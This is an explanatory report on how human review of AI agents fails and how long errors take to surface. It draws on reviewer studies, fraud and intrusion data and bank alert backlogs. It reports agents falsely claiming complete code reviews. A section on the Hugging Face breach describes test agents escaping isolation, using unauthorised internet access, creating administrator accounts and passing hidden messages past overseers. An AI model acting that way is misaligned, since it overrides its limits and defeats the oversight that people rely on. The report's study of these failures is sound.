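Dissanayake and colleagues then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or ask the agent about it. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

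In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The experiment produced usable results for 71 of these silent defects, and participants left 43 of them unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

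Most of these people had not signed without looking, as the counts for the 71 cases show:

| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop was from cases where participants checked something to cases where they checked the right thing. In one task, the code should have kept a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not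 realise what it meant.

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. That may add little, because agents can misreport what they checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the skipped files.

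After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks and interpreted the results better. Their confidence hardly changed, so it didn't indicate how well they were doing. Seeing the agent fail may also have made them more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure.

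The overall failure rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since participants resolved 8% in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Professional developers working on their own software might do better. But one task in three contained a silent defect, and reviewers who rarely encounter one might do worse.

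### Losing the skill to judge

In this experiment, more experienced programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less experienced programmers were no less confident, so a company could not rely on them to ask for help.

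Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a system takes over more of the work, its operators practise less and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Experts lose skills they once had, and newcomers may never acquire them. The World Economic Forum's article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may lose the ability to sense when someone has left out a clause on purpose.

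Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to the systems' output. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Reviewers would then find errors even harder to notice. The same loop could affect moderation software that learns from reviewers' decisions, as in Lykouris and Weng's model.

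One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan of many steps while the agent carries it out. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure how quickly reviewers of agents lose their skills. The experiment with the 36 programmers compared people of different ability at one time, so it supports the claim that reviewers need skill but not the claim that agents erode it. However, one of the 12 people interviewed before the experiment said that her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI.

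If the claim is right, reviewing more carefully would not be enough, because reviewers would also need to practice the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do it without AI. In the shop, the employee could decide some refund requests herself before seeing how the agent handled them.

### What the law treats as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. According to the World Economic Forum's article, regulators have made clear that an organisation cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee sign off each decision after a token review. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. A loan officer who reads every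 file closely but cannot change the software's decision would fail this test.

For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act (Art. 14) calls for overseers who can interpret a system's output, intervene and override it, and who stay alert to automation bias. The article objects that a regulation can ensure reviewers are able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so. The coding experiment supports this objection. Participants had the full requirements and could change the code freely, but most of the silent defects were still in the code they submitted. An employer can give reviewers authority and access to information through a job description, but has to measure whether they recognise errors.

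Some companies also worry that a reviewer's signature shifts the blame. The Next Web reports that IBM has warned of "liability laundering" when companies rely on a human in the loop. Amazon's alternative is to hold whoever deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the individual steps. This may make people more careful about which agents they deploy, but it doesn't help anyone catch a wrong action in time to reverse it.

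### Telling inspection from a signature

Managers may suspect rubber-stamping when reviewers approve nearly everything. But a high approval rate is also what a careful reviewer of a reliable system would produce. Suppose 2% of the shop's refunds are wrong and the employee never rejects a correct one. If she recognises 60% of the wrong ones, she approves

1 − 0.02 × 0.6 = 98.8%

of all refunds. If she approves everything unread, the rate is 100%. In a night with 150 refunds, three of them wrong, the difference is about two rejections. By chance alone, the careful employee would miss all three on about one such night in 16.

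The approval rate is informative when someone knows which items are wrong. The experiment on permission prompts could reveal a weakness because the researchers knew which actions overreached.

An organisation can create the same conditions by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If the employee really recognises 60% of wrong refunds, the chance that she misses five planted ones in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so a short test can expose someone who approves everything. Detecting a gradual decline takes much longer, because even with 100 planted refunds, her measured detection rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

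Airports already test whether baggage screeners notice threats. Their Threat Image Projection software adds a fictitious weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners at once if they have found a planted item. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to attend remedial training.

Planted errors can also make real ones easier to find. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, one in ten of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra images known to contain a T and showed the answer after each. Half of the students received 50 such images. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method increased them.

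Later experiments showed that the benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the real target. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people's eyes were drawn to shapes like the planted one, without their inspecting more of each image. If the shop plants only refunds to the wrong customer, the employee may get better at spotting those but not refunds of the wrong amount. Her test score would then overstate how well she finds other errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no gain in sensitivity from planted cases compared with having two people read each scan.

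Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, so in a busy queue they make more reviews late. At 27 refunds an hour, 5% of the employee's reviews come too late. If the shop adds one planted refund for every 20 real ones, arrivals rise to 28.35 an hour and, by the waiting-time formula, the late share rises to 19%. With one for every five, the ratio in the students' experiment, she would receive 32.4 an hour, more than she can handle.

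Review time is easier to measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. A review too short for someone to have read the item cannot have been an inspection, but a long review is weaker evidence that one took place. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing defects they had already found.

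Typing rate and cursor speed did not distinguish participants who resolved a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements and heart rate did not do so reliably. Those who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that rewarded visible activity could therefore favour reviewers who miss defects. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working towards whatever their employer measures. If the shop required two minutes for each refund, for example, the employee could leave the page open without reading it.

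Override rates show how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A falling rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped objecting. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. If the employee rejects fewer real refunds but still catches as many planted ones, the agent has probably improved. If both numbers fall, she is probably paying less attention.

### When more review lets more danger through

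If attention runs out, sending a reviewer more items could reduce the number of dangerous ones that the reviewer stops. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, demonstrates this with a simulation. Software gives each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer for approval. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

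r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With C set to 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

A dangerous action can get through because the software never sends it for review or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the software sent every action.

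Turan simulated the reviewer and assumed its fatigue curve rather than fitting it to observations of people, so the result follows from the assumption and is not evidence about real reviewers. Turan alone also decided which of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. When three language models with different instructions played reviewers and labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. Turan therefore claims only that danger rises again beyond some amount of review, not the percentages.

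That shape also depends on the assumption that the reviewer never recovers, since ℓ only increases in the formula. If the 125 actions came in five sessions of 25, with complete recovery in between, the same reviewer would stop every dangerous action, and sending everything would be the safest policy.

The order of review also matters. Extra harmless actions do damage only if they use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives, so they would not affect decisions about the riskiest actions if the reviewer took those first. An agent waiting for approval may not be able to wait for actions to be sorted by risk. Someone reviewing afterwards can often sort them, provided the most dangerous actions can still be reversed when the reviewer reaches them.

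## How long errors take to surface and how long they can be undone

An empty queue shows only that reviewers have decided everything that reached them. If the employee approved a wrong refund on Monday, or a risk score kept it out of her queue, nothing is waiting and the wrong customer still has the money. The mistake has to come to light some other way, perhaps through a complaint. The complaint then enters a queue of its own, someone decides on it, and someone carries out the undo. The shop can recall the money only if

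D + R + U < W

where D is the detection latency, R is the review latency of the complaint, U is the time the undo takes and W is the reversal window. If a reviewer finds the error on her first reading, as the employee did at 09:10 in the first example, D already includes the refund's wait in the queue, so R drops out of the sum.

### When only the typical error surfaces in time

Suppose the shop can recall refunds for ten hours, decides on complaints within an hour and needs another half-hour to cancel a payment. An error then has to surface within 8.5 hours. Half of the wrong refunds surface within two hours, so the typical one takes 3.5 hours from the mistake to the undo, which leaves plenty of time. But one in ten surfaces only after 26 hours, and one in a hundred after almost nine days. These figures fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.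 The share of errors that the shop can undo in time is then

Φ(ln((W − R − U) / m) / σ) = Φ(ln(8.5 / 2) / 2) = 0.77

where m is the median detection latency, σ measures how widely the times spread (here it is 2), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The other 23% surface too late. The formula also shows how much the shop would gain or lose by changing each part of the process:

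| Change | Share of errors undone in time |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Complaints decided at once | 78% |
| Every error surfaces in half the time | 86% |
| Window doubled to 20 hours | 87% |
| Window cut to one hour | 0% |

Deciding complaints at once helps so little because it allows one more hour for errors to surface, and few happen to surface in that hour. If the window for undoing errors were one hour, no error could be undone in time, however quickly it surfaced, because the queue and the undo alone take 90 minutes.

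A shop can easily overestimate how often it discovers errors in time, because recent records leave out errors that haven't surfaced yet. If a manager checks a batch of refunds 24 hours after the agent issued them, 89% of the errors will have surfaced, and 86% of those will have surfaced in time. The manager would estimate the share of late discoveries at 14%, when it is actually 23%. Neither figure includes errors that nobody ever notices.

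### What keeps a window open

How long the window lasts depends on what makes the undo possible:

| Action | What makes an undo possible | When the window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email with "undo send" | The mail service waits before sending | When the service sends the message |
| Deleting a file or code repository | The service keeps a recoverable copy | When the service's retention period ends |
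| Overwriting data | Someone has a backup from before the change | When the last such backup expires or someone deletes it |
| Refunding a card through Stripe | The merchant can cancel the refund | After a short period that Stripe does not specify |
| Wiring money to a fraudster abroad | Foreign authorities can stop the money | No fixed time, but the odds are best within 72 hours |
| Wiring money to a fraudster within the US | The receiving bank can freeze the account | When the money moves beyond the accounts investigators can trace |

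Even intact backups can't undo an error that goes unnoticed for longer than they are kept. If a shop keeps backups for 30 days and takes 31 days to notice that an agent has corrupted its price list, every remaining copy contains the corrupted list. Cardholders can dispute a payment well after the merchant can no longer cancel it, but a dispute may only move the loss to someone else.

The FBI publishes its procedure for handling fraudulent wires and the results. The victim asks their bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a recovery team then checks whether the case meets its criteria and asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. The victim's bank may also have to supply a letter of indemnity. All of these steps count towards U, and none can start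 until the victim realises that the payment was fraudulent.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 3,900 incidents in which the bureau tried to stop a transfer. Thieves tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The rate was 61% for transfers within the US, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad. These are shares of money, so a few large freezes could raise them, and they cover only cases the bureau took up. The frozen money also may not have been returned to the victims yet.

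The FBI's figures do not show how the success rate falls with time. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, works with foreign authorities to stop stolen money. It says only that it is most likely to succeed when someone reports the wire to law enforcement within 72 hours of the transaction. FinCEN says it has stopped more than $1.8 billion since its programme began, but this doesn't give a success rate without the total that victims reported.

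### Windows that close early

The 72 hours are only a guide, because the recipient can pass the money on at any moment. The FBI calls the next transfer a "second hop" and now tries to freeze those accounts too, if the complaint includes the details. In March 2025, a Missouri home buyer wired over $1.3 million to an account named in a fake email. The FBI's team had the account frozen, then learned that its owner was also a victim and that fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. When criminals take over a victim's account, they may make 50 or more transfers to different banks at the same time, and someone has to follow up on each one.

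An error can also stay reversible for longer than expected. In August 2025, home buyers who had wired over $449,000 to a fraudster reported it to their bank, and their lawyers tried without success to reach the receiving bank. The full amount was still in the account when the FBI's team asked for a freeze.

Whether a refund can be undone therefore depends more on whether the money has moved than on how much time has passed. Suppose customers who wrongly receive a refund spend or withdraw it at random times, after six hours on average. The chance that the money is still there after t hours is then exp(−t / 6). The typical error in the earlier example takes 3.5 hours to find and undo, well within the nominal ten hours, but by then the money is still there only 56% of the time.

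An error can also become impossible to undo once someone else relies on the result, as Waghmare and Sufi's third condition implies. If an agent wrongly confirms an order, the shop can no longer undo the mistake once the supplier ships the goods, and it may not know that they have shipped.

Computer intrusions are an extreme case. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into a network and then hand their access to another group, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The second group may wait before doing any damage, but a defender who closes the first group's way in after a minute may still have to remove the second group, which often has its own tools in place by then.

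Kutscher, a vice-president at the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, also describes ransomware groups that delete backups from cloud storage. A company that planned to restore last night's copy may discover during the attack that it no longer exists.

### How long intruders and frauds go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures *dwell time*, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects it. The median was 14 days in the targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. The sample includes only attacks that Mandiant investigated, so it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed and probably many that the victims handled themselves.

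Dwell time can be short because the attackers revealed themselves rather than because the defenders did well. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers' share was 44%, since they have to make contact to demand payment. When the victim learns of the attack this way, the dwell time may be only a few days, but the attacker chooses when it ends, often after the damage is done.

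Mandiant's figures also show that evidence can be deleted before anyone looks for it. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. The median dwell time in the espionage cases was 122 days, so at least half were discovered after 90-day logs would have lost their record of the intrusion's first day. Cases involving one stealthy piece of malware lasted 393 days on average. Someone who finds an intrusion that late may be able to remove it but unable to establish how it began or what the intruder took, and so unable to tell what needs repairing.

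Fraud by employees usually lasts much longer. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 22% lasted more than two years and 5% more than five. Schemes that took money through the till, such as false refunds, also had a median of 12 months. They cost the employer about $1,200 a month, perhaps too little for anyone to notice in the accounts.

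These durations overstate the age of most wrong payments, because a fraud is a series of acts and the ACFE measures from the first one. If an employee makes one false refund a week for a year, the last is a few days old when an auditor finds the pattern, and the average one is about six months old. The employer might still be able to reverse the latest refund, but none of the others. An agent that repeats the same mistake would also leave errors of widely different ages.

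How long a fraud lasted also varied with how it came to light:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit or management review | 12 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months |

Management review, the method closest to the shop's employee reading her log, uncovered 13% of the frauds. Tips uncovered 43%, and over half of the tips came from employees. The frauds found by these two methods had the same median duration. This doesn't prove that adding automated monitoring would shorten a particular fraud, because different methods may catch different schemes. Even with automated monitoring, seven months is far too long for errors that can be undone only within hours or days.

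The ACFE also found that losses rise with duration. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, and those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. Delay probably accounts for only part of the difference, because owners and executives ran longer frauds than other staff (a median of 23 months compared with eight) and took more than three times as much per month.

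Fraudsters and intruders try to avoid detection, and only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. An honest mistake by an agent might surface sooner because nobody is hiding it, but nobody may be looking for it either. Errors and deception outside companies can also take years to find or correct. Some hoaxes have stayed on Wikipedia for years, and the Australian government took years to reverse debts wrongly raised by its Robodebt scheme.

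### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with enough dates to separate what the agents did from when someone noticed, whom the company told and when the public learned of it:

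| What the agents did | Who discovered it, and when | Whom OpenAI notified | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May: left messages for one another on an internal server | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May | Nobody outside, as far as its report shows | 5 August |
| From 26 June: took control of that server | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders recognised the takeover on 5 July | The developer of the server's software, on 6 July | By 26 August |
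| 11–13 July: broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed on about 11 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |

The date Hugging Face noticed the break-in is an inference. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, and OpenAI dates the end of the break-in to 13 July. The headline's "ten days" is approximate. By its own dates, OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended.

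Disclosure dates alone would be a misleading measure of how long errors take to surface. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, several days after discovering and stopping it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible. OpenAI was running the agents but did not know that they had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

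OpenAI found the connection while investigating something else. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents had gained wider access that day. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The agents had been reaching the open internet without permission for 11 days before the alert, and the investigation then took about a day.

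The earlier warnings show that even a timely review of an alert does not end the detection latency if the reviewers do not recognise how serious the activity is. On 27 June, one day after the agents began taking over the server, responders investigating an alert correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. They also saw that the agents were using the server to pass messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server failed on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity, and only the investigation the next day revealed that the agents had full control of it.

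Information also failed to reach the people who could have acted on it. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's report, even after the investigation in early July, the message board's existence and meaning were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

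OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and restricted what they could do. It resumed the cybersecurity tests two days later. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages for one another. According to OpenAI, the model behind them had been trained during the period when agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access. If the model had learned in training to leave messages, repairing the server could not have removed that habit.

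Containment after 20 July was faster at first but slow to finish. Within hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut off the storage areas the agents used for messages. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. By then, some effects could no longer be undone. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and replacing a stolen credential prevents further use of it but doesn't recover what has already been copied.

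The dates of OpenAI's discoveries come mainly from its own account, though it had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check key findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period begins after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and ends six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

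## Money-laundering alerts at banks and payment firms

Banks and payment firms carry out most payments immediately and look for money laundering afterwards. Money laundering means moving money from crime through accounts and purchases to hide where it came from. The New York State Department of Financial Services requires the firms it licenses to monitor transactions "after their execution", according to its *Consent Order* (2023) with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The firms must also run a filter to stop payments that US sanctions forbid.

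The monitoring software raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern, such as a customer who normally moves small sums suddenly moving large ones. The threshold for an alert may be higher for customers the firm has rated low-risk. An analyst then reads the alert and either closes it or escalates it for investigation. If the firm concludes that it has reason to suspect a crime, it files a *suspicious activity report* with FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury.

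### What the reporting deadline covers

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR sets the same limit for money services businesses, a category that includes payment apps. A firm that has not identified a suspect gets another 30 days but may never delay filing beyond 60 days, according to *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

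An alert does not by itself start the 30-day clock for filing a suspicious activity report. BankersOnline's *When Does the 30-Day Time Period* shows that officials issued guidance on this in October 2000 and later updated it because it was ambiguous. In the version reprinted in BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock*, the 30 days begin when the firm concludes that it knows, or has reason to suspect, that the activity is reportable. Suppose software raises an alert on 1 March, an analyst first opens it on 10 May, and on 20 May she concludes that the payments look like laundering. On that reading, the report is due on 19 June, 110 days after the alert, even though the alert went unread for the first 70 days.

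Regulators can still penalise a firm for letting alerts wait, because the firm must also run an effective monitoring programme. Some firms also set their own deadlines. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, gave its analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report, according to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025).

None of these limits is designed to recover money. Thirty days is ten times the 72 hours within which FinCEN has the best odds of stopping a stolen wire. In a laundering scheme, the sender and the recipient may both want the payment to go through, so there may be no victim to ask for a recall.

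Even when there is a victim, the money can leave within a day. In the spring of 2021, a fraudster opened a Coinbase account in a company's name and got its daily withdrawal limit raised fiftyfold. In a single day, the fraudster moved more than $150 million from the company's bank account into the Coinbase account, converted it into cryptocurrency and sent it off the platform. Coinbase found out six days later, when the company's bank contacted it, and by then it had no funds left to freeze. A law enforcement investigation eventually led to the recovery of the money.

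A prompt review can stop the next payment, which NYDFS describes as one of the main reasons for monitoring. How soon the review must happen therefore depends on how often the customer sends money. At Block, case investigations began an average of 70 days after an alert. An account that made one suspicious payment a week could have made ten more in that time.

### Backlogs at HSBC, Coinbase and Block

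A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2012 that alerts had piled up unreviewed at HSBC's American bank. That year, HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and accepted an outside monitor under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a case while the company meets their conditions (Department of Justice, *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*). HSBC also owed $665 million in civil penalties (Corporate Crime Reporter, *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred*). These sums covered sanctions violations as well as monitoring failures, so they do not show what the backlog alone cost the bank.

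The New York orders against Coinbase and Block describe the queues in more detail:

| | Coinbase | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed alerts | Over 100,000 by the end of 2021 | About 18,000 in 2018, over 169,000 by 2020 |
| Customer growth | Sign-ups in May 2021 were 15 times the level of January 2020 | Cash App had about 54 million monthly active accounts by June 2023 |
| Staffing | Too few compliance staff, then over 1,000 contractors | Failed to predict how many staff it would need, later hired more |
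| Waiting time | Many alerts were months old | 70 days on average from alert to case |
| Late reports | Some came over six months after Coinbase first knew of the activity | 129 days on average from alert to report, some over a year |
| State penalty | $50 million | $40 million |
| Remedy | $50 million of compliance spending within two years, and a monitor | A monitor for 12 months, which NYDFS can extend |

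Coinbase's monthly transactions also rose 25-fold between January 2020 and November 2021. If alerts had grown at the same rate, they would have doubled about every five months. A team working at 90% of capacity would then have been overloaded in about three weeks, probably less time than it takes to hire and train an analyst. The order doesn't give monthly alert counts, so this is only an indication of how quickly spare capacity can run out.

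Coinbase also had a backlog of customer checks, which made its alert queue harder to manage. By the end of 2021, over 14,000 customers were waiting for enhanced due diligence, a closer check on who they are and where their money comes from. Firms use these checks to help set a customer's risk rating, which can determine which payments raise an alert. Coinbase and its affiliates still had over 10,000 open cases in July 2022. Coinbase had also begun to re-check older customers, but it did not restrict all of their accounts while it did so.

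At Block, the backlog of alerts grew by roughly 200 a day between 2018 and 2020, assuming steady growth. According to NYDFS, this happened because Block had not foreseen how Cash App's growth would affect the number of alerts and had introduced new monitoring tools that generated more of them. Better detection can therefore lengthen the queue if the firm doesn't add reviewers at the same time.

Block's average delays come from reports filed between February 2021 and September 2022, mostly after the date of the 169,000 figure. On average, Block began investigating a case ten days after its own deadline for a recommendation. This is consistent with a queue that remains late long after an overload begins, although the order does not include how quickly Block worked through its old alerts.

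Faster review would not have solved all of Block's problems, because some schemes were spread over too many accounts. One suspicious activity report covered 91 people who held 16,811 accounts and made 19,518 transactions totaling $1.6 million. That is about $82 per transaction and little more than one transaction per account. An analyst who looked at any one of those payments might reasonably have closed the alert, because the pattern was visible only to someone who could see that the accounts were linked.

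Block put the subjects of suspicious activity reports on a denylist, but it did not prevent anyone from opening a limited Cash App account with the same email address, phone number or device as someone on the list. Even a correct and timely review might therefore stop a person only until they opened another account.

### How much the penalties cost, and when

New York's $40 million penalty equals about 16 hours of Block's 2023 revenue. Block had also agreed in January 2025 to pay $80 million to 48 state regulators for violations of anti-money-laundering law, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*. The two penalties total about two days of revenue. New York's penalty covered weak cybersecurity governance and poor disclosure to customers as well as the backlog. The New York order does not state how much Block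 saved by employing too few analysts, which one would need to know to work out whether the backlog was profitable.

The penalties also come late. New York imposed its penalty in April 2025, about seven years after the first backlog. Coinbase had known of some of its compliance problems since at least 2018, and regulators examined it in 2020, but the order against it came in January 2023. A fast-growing firm can become several times larger before it is fined.

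Regulators have continued to bring cases over weak monitoring. In August 2025, a virtual currency trust company settled with New York for $48.5 million, a $26.5 million penalty plus $22 million to be spent on compliance. According to Orrick's *NYDFS announces $48.5M settlement over anti-money laundering deficiencies* (2025), the company had significant gaps in transaction monitoring and failed to pass warning signs on to senior managers and the board. A warning sign that reviewers notice but do not escalate has the same effect as an unread alert, as OpenAI's leaders discovered with the agents' message board.

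Block agreed to pay another $45 million in July 2026, this time over fraud on Cash App and misleading advertising rather than unread alerts. In *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026), the New York Attorney General accuses the company of falsely implying that its users had the same protections as bank customers.

### What happened when Coinbase cleared its queue

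In late 2021, Coinbase told its regulator that it could clear the backlog by the end of February 2022. It hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" the alerts, a temporary workforce about a quarter the size of its worldwide staff. In April 2022, it reported that the backlog was gone.

By then Coinbase had reason to doubt the result. Its own quality reviews had found serious problems with some contractors' work by March. In May it brought in an audit firm to check three contractors, presumably companies and not individuals, since between them they had closed about 73,000 alerts. The auditors reported in July that more than half of the closed alerts they sampled had failed the quality check. The worst results were for particular kinds of alert:

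| Contractor | Failure rate in a sample of one kind of alert | Alerts Coinbase decided to review again |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96% of 186 alerts | About 11,000 |
| Second | 73% | About 41,000 |

The two contractors' alerts made up about 71% of the 73,000. Coinbase therefore had to read some 52,000 alerts twice, the second time months after the first. It had finished an initial re-review by the time of the order.

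The order doesn't define a failed check, so a failure may mean that an analyst reached the right decision but documented it badly, not that the contractor missed a crime. The sample covered only one kind of alert, so the 96% doesn't necessarily apply to everything that contractor closed. But the regulator found cases in the backlog that Coinbase should have identified and stopped earlier, including possible money laundering and potential drug trafficking.

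Time pressure may not have been the main cause of the errors. If 1,000 contractors had shared 100,000 old alerts equally, each would have read only about 100, though new alerts were also arriving. NYDFS instead describes failures in preparation and supervision. The training was not suitable for so many people, and Coinbase did not properly track who attended. The contractor organisations did not always check quality to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks. In terms of the capacity condition, Coinbase greatly increased the available reviewer time, C, without making sure that an hour of review by a contractor was as effective as an hour by a trained analyst.

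Coinbase learned that the work was bad only because somebody reread a sample of the closed alerts. The backlog figure did not measure the quality of the work.

### TD Bank and the payments nobody monitored

A bank can also keep its queue short by monitoring very little. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* describes how TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, left 92% of its transaction volume out of automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. These transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payments such as wages and bills between US banks.

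The bank also added no new scenarios to its monitoring from 2014 to 2022, although it introduced new products in that time and knew the system had weaknesses. Prosecutors attribute this to executives who put a "flat cost paradigm" and customer convenience ahead of adequate controls. They do not claim that the bank was trying to avoid a backlog, but keeping costs flat limits how many analysts a bank can employ, and therefore how many alerts it can handle.

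As a rough estimate, monitoring everything would have multiplied the number of alerts by 12.5 if the unmonitored 92% had produced them at the same rate as the other 8%. Wages and household bills probably look suspicious less often than other payments. But even at a tenth of the rate, the number of alerts would have more than doubled, which would overload any team already busy half the time. The bank would have had to hire more analysts, make its scenarios more selective or accept a backlog.

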